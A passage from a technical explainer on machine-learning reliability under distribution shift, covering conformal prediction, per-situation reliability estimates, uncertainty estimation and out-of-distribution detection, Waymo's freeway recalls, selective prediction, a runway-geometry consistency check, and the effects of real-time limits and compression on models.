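*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses some of the fresh labels to train an audit model, which estimates the probability that the old model is right about a given input. If the old model predicts "fraud" and the audit model estimates a 70% chance that this is right, the combined prediction is 70% fraud and 30% no fraud. Engineers then calibrate the combined prediction on the remaining labels. Average coverage on the new population reaches the target even if the audit model is poor, although the prediction sets may be large.

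A second version guarantees coverage separately for cases with high and low audit scores. How well it protects the cases in which the old model really is unreliable depends on the accuracy of the audit model. For a group defined by the old model's true reliability, the possible shortfall in coverage is

(1 + α) × (share of all cases put in the wrong group)/(share of all cases in this group).

If 10% of cases are truly unreliable, the audit model puts 2% of all cases in the wrong group, and α is 0.1, then coverage in the unreliable group could be 22 percentage points below the target.

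Both versions assume that the fresh labels and future cases are exchangeable. This assumption is reasonable after a hospital installs a new scanner, but less so for fraud detection, where criminals keep changing their methods.

### Separate estimates for each situation

If engineers can list the conditions that affect a model, they can estimate its reliability separately for each one. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operating domain into situations such as "rain at night" and counts a component's successes and failures in each. After *r* successes and *s* failures, it estimates the success rate as (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2), with an uncertainty of 2/(*r* + *s* + 2), which shrinks as evidence accumulates.

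They applied this to an object detector on images from car cameras. The table gives the detector's recall for people, the share of labeled people it found.

| Situation | People | Detected | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions pooled | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
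| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled figure is almost the same as the one for clear days, so it hides the poor result in fog. Even a sample of 22 people in fog is enough to suggest a serious problem. If they were independent cases, the 95% confidence interval for recall would run from about 8% to 45%. But some may have appeared in the same image, which would weaken the evidence. The counts also treat a distant, half-hidden person the same as someone directly in front of the car.

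Separate estimates for each situation remain useful when the mix of conditions changes. If one in ten pedestrians now appears in fog at dawn or dusk and the rest on clear days, the expected recall is 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.61. This assumes that recall within each situation stays the same. CUBICS never discounts old evidence, so it would respond slowly to a gradual decline in recall within a situation.

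The system may not be sure which situation it is in. CUBICS therefore divides each observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities *E*ᵢ:

- after a success, *r*ᵢ increases by *E*ᵢ for each situation *i*;
- after a failure, *s*ᵢ increases by *E*ᵢ.

If the system assigns a probability of 80% to fog and 20% to clear weather, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 failures to the fog count and 0.2 to the clear-weather count.

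A few misjudged situations can distort an estimate that rests on little data. Suppose the system misclassifies 1% of the clear-day observations as fog at dawn or dusk. This adds about 42 observations with a recall of 65% to the original 22. The recall estimate for fog rises from 0.25 to 0.51, while its reported uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030. The same happens, without any outright mistake, if the system assigns a 1% probability of fog to every clear-day image.

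Herd and colleagues reassigned up to half of the clear-day evidence to other situations and found that the estimates became more optimistic and more alike. They conclude that such errors mainly reduce the benefit of separate estimates and do not produce false precision. The example above suggests that they can in rare situations, because the estimate becomes too high and appears more certain. A car that mistakes fog for clear weather would also use the wrong estimate while driving.

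Adding more conditions makes each situation more specific but leaves less data for each. Ten yes-or-no conditions already give 1,024 situations.

### Can a system tell when it has left its operating domain?

A car can respond to fog by slowing down or handing over control, but it first has to recognize the fog. Suppose a share π of inputs lies outside the operating domain and the domain detector fails to flag a share *m* of those. If the model's error rate inside the domain is at most ε, the overall rate of errors without a warning is at most

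ε + π*m*.

For example, if 1% of inputs lie outside the domain and the detector misses 5% of them, they add at most one unflagged error per 2,000 inputs.

Showing that *m* is small is difficult. By the rule of three, a team needs about 300 independent examples from outside the domain, all correctly flagged, to show with 95% confidence that the domain detector misses at most 1% of such cases. The result applies only to conditions like those in the examples. A learned domain detector also has its own operating domain, and distribution shift can make it fail. If it uses the same camera as the pedestrian detector, fog or a dirty lens may cause both to fail.

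Some boundaries don't require a learned detector. A car can use a clock and a map to determine whether it is night and whether it is on a freeway. These rules are coarse but easy to check, so a company may choose a narrower domain than its model could handle.

A car that recognizes a dangerous condition must also respond to it safely. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes a defect in the company's driverless cars. On higher-speed roads, the cars could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable but slow down instead of stopping. As a temporary remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its operations and updated its maps, according to NHTSA.

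### Waymo's freeway suspension

Freeway construction changes where a car can safely drive, sometimes overnight. In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones at least 13 times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Six cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix. Seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, all on the same day.

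According to the report, the software in the Bay Area incidents gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. Better recognition alone would not correct the weighting. Waymo restricted freeway driving, then updated the software to recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures. It began resuming freeway driving on June 25.

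In November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety." Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). A new recall followed, according to *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026).

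Waymo's strong safety record on city streets could not have ruled out this problem. The company had too few freeway miles to compare its cars with human drivers, and crash counts leave out cars that drive through a closure without crashing. The state's order bans far more than the dangerous cases, since most freeway miles have no construction. But a car can identify a freeway from its map, while a ban limited to construction zones would depend on the car's ability to recognize them, which had failed.

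KQED reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than 1% of the closures they approach, Waymo would need about 300 independent encounters without an entry. Seven cars passing the same cones would not count as seven independent encounters, because they run the same software and face the same scene.

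## Can a model tell, while running, when it is likely to be wrong?

A car can use a map to tell whether it is on a freeway, but no map shows which objects its detector will misclassify. Engineers therefore have the system estimate the uncertainty of each output while running, without access to the true answer. If the uncertainty is too high, the system can slow down or hand over control.

### What makes an estimate useful?

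The Lamarr Institute's *Uncertainty estimation* (2022) sets three requirements. Confidence should be calibrated, meaning it matches how often the model is right. Uncertainty should be higher for wrong outputs than for right ones. It should also rise for inputs unlike the training data, such as a pedestrian in a lion costume.

The usual measure of how well confidence matches frequency is the expected calibration error. Engineers sort test answers into bins by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

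calibration error = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|,

where bin *k* holds *n*ₖ of the *N* answers. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 80 are right, it misses by 10 percentage points.

Engineers measure ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Useless scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Brier score, where lower is better, combines calibration and ranking in one number. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

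The table applies these measures to four ways of scoring the same 100 answers, of which 80 are right.

| Confidence | Calibration error | Ranking | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 10 points | 0.5 | 0.170 |
| 80% for every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.160 |
| 99% for the right answers, 95% for the wrong ones | 19.8 points | 1 | 0.181 |
| 95% for 80 answers (76 right), 20% for the other 20 (4 right) | 0 | 0.875 | 0.070 |

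Giving every answer the base rate of 80% as its score makes calibration perfect, but the system can't decide which answers to reject when they all have the same score. The scores in the third row rank the answers perfectly, but a system that accepted every answer scored above 90% would accept all 20 mistakes.

Measured calibration error also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 85% confidence, all of them correct, and another 50 with 95% confidence, of which 40 are correct. If the two groups are in separate bins, confidence and accuracy differ by 15 points in each. If they share a bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the measured error is zero.

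### How the main estimators work

A classifier's last layer produces a score *z* for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

Temperature scaling replaces the usual temperature *T* of 1 with the value that best fits held-back labeled data. A value above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. In a two-class task, if answers with 90% confidence are right only 80% of the time, a temperature of about 1.6 lowers their confidence to 80%. This adds almost no computation at run time and never changes the predicted class. But with two classes it also leaves the ranking of answers by confidence unchanged, so it cannot help the system separate mistakes from correct answers.

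A deep ensemble consists of several networks that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. The system averages their probabilities and treats disagreement as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two networks both give a 50% probability that an image shows a pedestrian, while for another image one gives 99% and the other 1%. The average is 50% in both cases. Entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, distinguishes them. It is 1 bit for a 50% probability and 0 for certainty, and

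epistemic part = entropy of the average − average of the entropies.

For the first image this is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, so all the uncertainty is counted as aleatoric. For the second it is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits, so nearly all of it is epistemic. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, caution that this split depends on the chosen model and features and is not a property of the data. The networks may also all make the same mistake, and the epistemic part is then close to zero because they agree.

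Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty using a single network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. If engineers leave it on at run time, each pass over the same input gives a slightly different result, and the spread of the results serves as the uncertainty estimate. The variants of the network closely resemble each other, so the method tends to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data.

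Ensembles and dropout both need several passes per input. At SMIRK's median of 22 milliseconds per pass, five passes in sequence would take 110 milliseconds, more than the 100 available for each frame.

Distance-based methods need only one pass. They compare a new input with the training data using the network's features, the numbers that one of its later layers computes. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance *d* between the features *h* and the average features *μ* of a class:

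*d*² = (*h* − *μ*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*).

The matrix *C* describes how the features vary among training examples, so a deviation counts more in directions where those examples vary little.

Input features can also be used to set an error limit for each input. Sanad, Sikal and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction*, studied a model that predicts how many instructions a processor will execute per second. On programs left out of training, its average error was 0.9%, but some errors reached about 26%. They grouped training inputs with similar features into clusters and set a limit for each cluster based on the model's errors in that cluster. About 94% of the errors on unfamiliar programs stayed within these limits, which were about 17% tighter than a single limit for all inputs. The 94% was measured in testing and is not guaranteed for other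 programs.

An evidential network outputs a number for each class that works like a count of supporting examples. With evidence *r* and *s* for two classes, the probability of the first class is (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2) and the uncertainty is 2/(*r* + *s* + 2), the same formulas CUBICS uses. CUBICS gets *r* and *s* by counting real successes and failures, but an evidential network only predicts them. With no evidence for either class, the probability is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. With nine units for each, the probability is still 50%, but the uncertainty falls to 0.1. The basic method doesn't ensure that the evidence is low for inputs far from the training data, so the network can be overconfident there. Some versions address this by training on examples of unfamiliar inputs, and others by estimating how common an input's features were in training.

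When a model predicts a quantity, it can have a second output, *σ*, for the standard deviation of its error. Training then minimizes

(*y* − *μ*)²/(2*σ*²) + ln *σ*,

where *y* is the true value and *μ* the prediction. For an error of 4, this loss is 8 if *σ* is 1, 1.9 if *σ* is 4, and 2.8 if *σ* is 16. The loss is therefore lowest when *σ* matches the typical error on similar inputs. For an unfamiliar input, *σ* is only an extrapolation. An ensemble can account for some of the missing epistemic uncertainty by adding the variance of its networks' predictions to the average *σ*².

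The table compares resource requirements with those of a single ordinary network and includes Gillis and Trappenberg's ratings. "High" means comparable to a deep ensemble, and "medium" means clearly better than plain output probabilities.

| Method | Training cost | Cost per input | Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1, plus a calibration set | 1 | not rated | improves on familiar data only |
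| Ensemble of *M* networks | *M* | *M* | high | high |
| Monte Carlo dropout with *S* passes | 1 | *S* | medium | medium |
| Distance-based | 1, plus a constraint on the features | 1 | high | medium to high |
| Evidential | 1 | 1 | medium to high | medium |

The ratings draw on studies with different data and networks, so small differences between them mean little.

### Does confidence fall when accuracy does?

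Distribution shift would be much less dangerous if a model's confidence fell as much as its accuracy did. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether this happens in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They distorted test photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The table gives the median calibration error across the distorted test sets, in percentage points, and the error that a quarter of the sets exceeded.

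| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter above | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probabilities | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Calibration got worse with stronger distortion for every method. Temperature scaling fits its one number to undistorted images, so it cannot correct for the distortion. Ensembles were the most robust to distortion, and ensembles of five networks provided most of the benefit.

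Because artificial distortions may be a poor guide to real changes, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models for eight tasks with real shifts, such as new hospital scanners and different stains for tissue samples (*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, 2025). Ensembles of classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models (large models with broad initial training) were the best calibrated.

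For a single network, the most effective correction was to add unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set, about a tenth as many as it already contained. With these pictures, ordinary temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed for distribution shift. The pictures probably help by raising the temperature, which lowers confidence on every input. This would also explain why calibration on familiar data often got worse. In ensembles, the pictures often did harm, and calibrating each network normally before averaging worked better.

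Results from 2026 suggest the problem remains unsolved. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested satellite-image classifiers under increasing cloud cover. Temperature scaling left the calibration error almost unchanged, and ensembles removed only part of it. A Gaussian-process output layer, which accounts for how similar an input is to the training data, roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud.

*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) instead changes the training and reports a lower calibration error than most other methods at every level of distortion on CIFAR images. Roschewitz and colleagues, however, found that special training losses gave no consistent benefit once the outputs were recalibrated.

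### Recognizing a new kind of input

Novelty detection, or out-of-distribution detection, means deciding whether an input comes from the same population as the training data. SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images is an example. The detector computes a score, such as the input's distance from the training data, and flags inputs that score above a threshold. Engineers can use familiar data to set the false alarm rate, but they can't measure the miss rate for unforeseen novelties because they have no examples of them.

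Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no method can learn out-of-distribution detection in general. They call the task learnable if a single method that sees only familiar examples gets arbitrarily close to the best possible error rate as the examples increase, for every pair of familiar and novel populations under consideration.

A method cannot learn from its training data when best to flag unfamiliar inputs if some of them look the same as familiar ones. Suppose a blurred shape at dusk could be a pedestrian, which the training data include, or a kangaroo, which they don't. If kangaroos are rare on this road, the best rule is to accept such shapes, and if they are common, the best rule is to flag them. The training data don't show how common kangaroos are, so any rule the method learns will be wrong in one of these situations.

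Ruling out overlap between familiar and novel inputs is not enough either. Any finite training set leaves gaps, and the inputs in a gap may be familiar or novel. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that these gaps can make detecting novel inputs impossible, even with unlimited examples and rules of any complexity.

They also found conditions under which detection is learnable. One is that every novel input lies more than a fixed distance τ from all familiar ones. The detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag everything else. It will never accept a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. But it can need an enormous number of examples. If each input consists of ten measurements and familiar data fill the whole range, dividing each measurement into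 ten steps gives ten billion cells to cover.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang and colleagues extended the impossibility results to methods that only rank inputs by novelty. They also concluded that detection is learnable when novel images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. The theorems therefore allow good detectors for particular kinds of novelty, but not one that works for all kinds, so a detector's success at recognizing snow is little evidence that it will recognize a kangaroo.

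### Features a network discards

Training rewards a classifier only for separating its classes, so its later layers may discard everything else. Suppose each input consists of a shape and a temperature reading, and the label depends only on the shape. The network may learn features that don't depend on the temperature. If a broken sensor then reports 1,000 degrees, the features stay the same, and so does their distance to the training data. If two inputs have the same features, no score computed from those features can distinguish them. An ensemble won't help if none of its networks use the temperature.

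A pedestrian detector may have the same weakness. A life-size photograph of a person on the back of a van could produce the same features as a real pedestrian, even though the flat surface and the van's edges would reveal the difference.

Some distance-based methods reduce this risk by requiring inputs that are far apart to have features that are far apart. One such method, SNGP, limits how much each layer can stretch distances and replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, it matches the calibration of a deep ensemble with about as much computation as one pass.

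Pixel distance between images is a poor measure of what matters on a road, because a change in brightness alters every pixel and a cable across the lane alters only a few. Features from large pretrained models may help more, because they retain information useful for many tasks. Gillis and Trappenberg cite evidence that such features can greatly improve the detection of novelties that resemble familiar classes.

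### Declining to answer

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its uncertainty score is low enough. A stricter threshold usually lowers the error rate but leaves more cases unanswered. Researchers plot this trade-off as a risk-coverage curve, which shows the error rate on answered cases against the share of cases answered. "Coverage" here means the share answered, not how often a prediction set contains the true answer.

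The table gives four points on such a curve for an invented classifier and 10,000 held-back test cases.

| Minimum confidence | Cases answered | Errors | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 500 | 5.0% |
| 80% | 9,000 | 225 | 2.5% |
| 95% | 7,000 | 49 | 0.7% |
| 99% | 5,000 | 20 | 0.4% |

The system could answer 9,500 cases without an error if the ranking were perfect, but if the ranking were useless, the error rate would stay near 5% however many cases the system declined.

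Suppose a team can accept at most 1% wrong answers. Among test answers where the model's confidence is at least 95%, 0.7% are wrong, and the 95% upper confidence limit on the true error rate is 0.89%. Because the team compared three thresholds, it should correct for the possibility that one passed by chance, as in Learn then Test. Testing each threshold at a third of the permitted 5% error probability raises the limit to 0.95%, which is still below 1%. The team can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of the answers above this threshold are wrong.

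This guarantee doesn't require calibrated confidence. If the scores rank answers poorly, the system has to decline more cases. But the guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same population as the test cases, and even then the errors may be concentrated in one group, such as children. It also doesn't cover the 30% of cases the system declines, which a person or a fallback has to handle.

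Unfamiliar inputs can make a model's confidence unreliable. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with at least 90% confidence were right.

### Checking a runway detector against geometry

An aircraft that lands by camera can also check its model against the known dimensions of the runway. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) combines this knowledge with learned uncertainty.

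Their network locates the four corners of a runway in a 224 × 224 pixel image. For each corner, it computes a coarse grid of scores, turns them into probabilities with softmax, and returns the average of the cell positions weighted by those probabilities. If two neighboring cells each have a probability of 50%, the result lies halfway between them, so it can be more precise than the grid. A small additional layer, trained with the loss for learned variance, predicts a standard deviation for each of the corner's two coordinates.

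The researchers used 10,093 images for training and 1,261 for validation from LARD, a dataset of runway images with labeled corners. They compared their design with the more common one, in which fully connected layers calculate the coordinates.

| Base network | Average error, fully connected layers | Average error, weighted grid |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.46 pixels | 0.80 pixels |
| ResNet50 | 2.50 pixels | 0.65 pixels |
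| EfficientNet B5 | 10.59 pixels | 0.50 pixels |

All the models processed 30 to 60 images a second on a consumer laptop. The researchers cropped each image around the runway, so in practice another component would have to find the runway first.

The remaining experiments used ResNet18 with the weighted grid, which typically predicted standard deviations of about one pixel. The researchers checked the calibration of these predictions by comparing the predicted probability of different error sizes with how often such errors occurred. The two agreed well, but the network was slightly overconfident. Increasing every standard deviation by about 20% would have calibrated it fully on the validation images.

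Valentin and colleagues do not rely on this uncertainty alone, because the network may be confident but badly wrong on unfamiliar images. They added a consistency check adapted from satellite navigation, where receivers compare signals from several satellites to detect a faulty one:

1. Find the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the predicted corners, giving uncertain corners less weight.
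2. Calculate where a camera in that position would see the real corners.
3. Divide each gap between the predicted and calculated coordinates by its predicted standard deviation, then add up the squares. The full method also corrects the gaps for the effect of the fit.
4. Flag the image if the total exceeds a threshold.

Four corners provide eight coordinates, and the fit has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation. If the errors follow the predicted normal distributions, the total has a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom. It then exceeds a threshold *t* with probability e^(−*t*/2), so a threshold of 9.2 gives a false alarm rate of 1%.

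The check depends on good calibration. If the true standard deviations are 20% larger than predicted, the totals grow by 44% and the false alarm rate rises from 1% to about 4%. If the predicted standard deviations are too large, the check misses more faults.

On the validation images, the totals closely followed the expected distribution. The researchers then simulated a fault by moving the far end of the runway 184 m from its true position. The totals for these cases were clearly separate from the normal ones, because no camera position could fit both the correct near corners and the misplaced far ones.

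This result is promising, but the test covered only one kind of fault, and a large one. Valentin and colleagues note that the check becomes weaker when the errors at different corners are correlated. This is because, for small errors, six of the eight independent ways the coordinates can be wrong look just like a change in the aircraft's position or orientation. The fit absorbs these errors, so the check can detect only the remaining two. The network could also mistake a parallel runway of the same size for the right one without causing any inconsistency.

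Using more points would help. Eight points provide 16 coordinates, which leaves ten independent ways to detect an error instead of two. But errors that look like a real change of position would still go undetected.

### Evidence or guarantee?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) use run-time uncertainty in such an argument for a self-parking car. They start from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and trace the conditions that contribute to it, including fog, poor light and speed. A Bayesian network, which describes how probabilities depend on each other, combines these conditions with uncertainty about the model and its data. While the car drives, the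 network estimates how likely the object detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

This approach can lower the estimate in fog even if the detector's confidence stays high. But the result depends on the assumed links between conditions and failures, so it is evidence for the safety case rather than a guarantee.

An uncertainty estimate can support a guarantee if its threshold has been tested on enough independent cases, as in the selective prediction example, but the guarantee covers only inputs from the same population. For novel inputs, engineers have evidence only about the kinds they have tried. A geometric check adds stronger evidence than a second score from the same network because it can detect some errors that are not apparent from the network's confidence.

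The most relevant figure for a safety case is how often the model is dangerously wrong without a warning. If the model is wrong in 2% of cases and a monitor flags 90% of those errors, 0.2% of cases are unflagged errors. To measure what share of errors the monitor flags, engineers need examples of the model's errors, which become harder to collect as the model improves. As with domain detectors, they need about 300 independent examples, all flagged, to show that at most 1% of errors go unflagged. If the model is wrong once in 1,000 cases, they need about 300,000 labeled cases to find that many errors.

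## How do limits on time, energy and memory change the result?

Running SMIRK's detector five times per frame would improve its uncertainty estimate but take longer than the 100 milliseconds available. Designers of real-time systems often face this kind of trade-off. A car, drone or hospital server has limited time, energy and memory, and a model that fits within these limits may give different answers from the one its engineers tested on a large computer.

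### Accepting a rougher answer on time

*Scheduling Real-Time, Periodic Jobs Using Imprecise Results*, by Liu, Lin and Natarajan, considered systems in the 1980s in which a late result counts as a fault. They proposed returning a less precise result before the deadline. They call a process monotone if its intermediate result never becomes less accurate as it runs. Such a process needs some minimum time to reach an acceptable result and a longer time to finish.

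A scheduler can use the gap between the time a task needs for an acceptable result and the time it needs for a full one. *Scheduling Periodic Jobs That Allow Imprecise Results* divides each task into a mandatory part and an optional part that follows it. Suppose a detector and a tracker share one processor and must both finish within 100 milliseconds. Their full results take 60 and 50 milliseconds, which exceeds the limit by 10. If acceptable results take only 30 and 20 milliseconds, the scheduler can meet the deadline and divide the remaining 50 milliseconds between the two optional parts.

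The method suits some tasks better than others. A rough result for one video frame harms only that frame, but a tracker that starts from its last estimate carries the error forward. The program also needs a way to judge whether an intermediate result is good enough. Liu and colleagues give the example of Newton's method, which finds a value of *x* where *f*(*x*) = 0 by improving a guess. The program can check each guess by calculating how far *f*(*x*) is from zero. An image classifier can't check its answer this way because the true label isn't available, so it has to rely on an uncertainty estimate.

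*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for a computation that can stop at any point and return a result whose value depends on the time spent. An algorithm's performance profile, *Q*(*t*), gives the quality of its result after time *t*. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes two kinds of anytime algorithm. An interruptible algorithm can return its current result at any time. A contract algorithm must be given its running time in advance and may have no result until that time is up. For example, a system makes a contract decision when it chooses between a small, fast network and a large, slow one before processing an image.

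### Why restarting costs a factor of four

Engineers can still use a contract algorithm when they don't know the deadline. They run it for 1 millisecond, then restart it for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and when interrupted they return the result of the longest finished run. The worst time to interrupt is just before a run ends. Near the end of the 8-millisecond run, for example, almost 15 milliseconds have passed, but the best available result comes from the 4-millisecond run. With doubling, the longest finished run always lasts at least a quarter of the total time.

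Doubling is the best choice. If each run is *b* times as long as the previous one, the worst-case ratio of total time to longest finished run approaches

*b*²/(*b* − 1).

This ratio is 4 for *b* = 2 and 4.5 for both *b* = 1.5 and *b* = 3. Bernstein and colleagues cite a 1999 proof that no sequence of runs on a single processor can guarantee a ratio below 4. They proved that with *m* processors the best ratio is (*m* + 1)^(1 + 1/*m*)/*m*, or about 2.6 for two processors and 1.9 for four.

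The factor of four applies to time, and the loss of quality can be much larger or smaller. After 60 milliseconds, the answer is at least as good as that of a 15-millisecond run. If the algorithm needs 20 milliseconds to produce anything useful, this guarantee doesn't ensure a useful answer. The guarantee also relies on longer runs never giving worse answers, which engineers can't take for granted with neural networks.

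### How networks save computation

An early-exit network has extra classifiers attached to its intermediate layers. In the usual design, it returns the first answer whose confidence exceeds a threshold. Suppose 60% of images exit after 3 milliseconds and the rest take 10. The average is 5.8 milliseconds, but the longest time is still 10. If fog makes images harder to classify and only 10% exit early, the average rises to 9.3 milliseconds. A drone whose battery was chosen for the clear-weather average could run short of energy in fog.

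A deadline can trigger the exit instead, which makes the network interruptible. But a later layer may misclassify an image that an earlier one classified correctly, so the performance profile can rise on average but fall for a particular image.

Adjustable networks let engineers choose how much of each layer to run. Running half the channels in every layer cuts multiplications to about a quarter, because each layer then has half as many inputs and half as many outputs. Halving an image's height and width saves about as much in a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image. But it also shrinks a distant pedestrian from 40 pixels tall to 20, and small objects are already hard to detect. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) measured a standard detector's average precision on driving video, a score from 0 to 100 for how well it finds objects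 and how accurately it boxes them. The detector scored 52.4 on large objects and 12.2 on small ones.

Pruning removes weights or whole channels that seem to contribute little. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests ways of shrinking detectors for LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Its own method cut the PointRCNN detector's average processing time from 48.0 to 38.5 milliseconds and its peak memory from 408 to 188 megabytes. But a smaller model is not necessarily much faster. On one dataset, the same method cut the memory of another detector, SECOND, by 22.7% but its processing time by only 2.6%.

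The choice of pruning method also affects accuracy on corrupted sensor data. Network Slimming, an older method, produced a version of PointRCNN that was slower and larger than the version from the new method, and its average precision on this data was 7.57 points lower.

Quantization can shrink a model with 7 billion parameters from 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter to 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values. Spread evenly from −1 to 1, these values are 0.13 apart. If the range has to stretch from −10 to 10 to include a single weight of 10, the values are 1.33 apart, and every weight between −1 and 1 is rounded to either −0.67 or 0.67. Engineers limit this rounding error by giving small groups of weights separate ranges or by keeping unusually large weights at higher precision.

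### Losses that an average hides

A compressed model can have almost the same average accuracy as the original and still be much worse for some people. Suppose wheelchair users make up 1% of pedestrians in a test, and compression cuts the detection rate for them from 80% to 40%. That alone lowers the overall detection rate by only 0.4 percentage points. Engineers therefore need to retest each group separately after compressing a model.

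A compressed model can be as accurate as the original and still give different answers. If compression turns 2% of the answers from right to wrong and corrects another 2%, accuracy stays the same but 4% of the answers change. This matters if a doctor has learned which cases the original model gets wrong.

Compression also affects guarantees that depend on confidence scores. In selective prediction, if compression raises a wrong answer's confidence from 94% to 96%, the answer now passes a 95% threshold. A conformal threshold has a similar problem, because the calibration scores come from the original model and the new scores come from the compressed one. The proof of coverage requires both to come from the same model. The remedy is to compress the model first and calibrate it afterward.

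Large language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and keep stored numbers for every earlier token, so they need more memory as the text grows. Storing these numbers at lower precision (quantization) or discarding some of them saves memory, but a test on short prompts may not reveal any resulting loss of accuracy. The chance of a changed token also grows with the length of the answer. If compression changes the chosen token 0.1% of the time, a 10-token answer has a 1% chance of containing a change, and a 1,000-token answer has a 63% chance. Many such changes are harmless, but a changed digit in a drug dose could harm a patient.

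### A late answer describes the past

A car moving at 30 meters per second travels 3 meters in 100 milliseconds. If a detector takes that long, even a perfect answer describes the scene as it was when the car was 3 meters further back.

Standard tests do not account for processing time because they compare the detector's answer with the image it processed. Li and colleagues instead compared the latest available answer with the current scene at every video frame, and average precision fell from 38.0 to 6.2. Better scheduling, tracking objects between frames and predicting their movement raised it to 17.8. Simulating an unlimited number of graphics processors (GPUs) raised it only to 20.3. More processors let a system handle more frames at once, but as *Chanakya* (2021) notes, they do not make each frame's result arrive sooner.

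The best detector in these tests was neither the fastest nor the most accurate. Li and colleagues also found that a processor can sometimes give fresher answers by waiting for the next picture. Suppose a camera takes a picture every 33.3 milliseconds and the detector needs 60 milliseconds to process one. If the detector starts as a picture arrives, then when it finishes, the latest picture is 27 milliseconds old and a new one will arrive in 7 milliseconds. If it always starts on the latest picture immediately, the answer in use is about 103 milliseconds old on average. If it waits for the new picture, the average age falls to 93 milliseconds.

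Later work trains detectors to predict the scene as it will be when their output arrives. *Bend the Clock* (Sen, Cottereau and colleagues, 2026) applied this to event cameras, which report brightness changes at individual pixels rather than whole pictures. On driving data, even boxes that were perfect to begin with scored only 72.96 after a delay of 33.3 milliseconds. Predicting ahead recovered 71% of the accuracy the paper's detector lost to delay and added 0.84 milliseconds of computation. On fast-flying birds and insects, the detector scored 20.95, compared with 2.25 for the best conventional detector.

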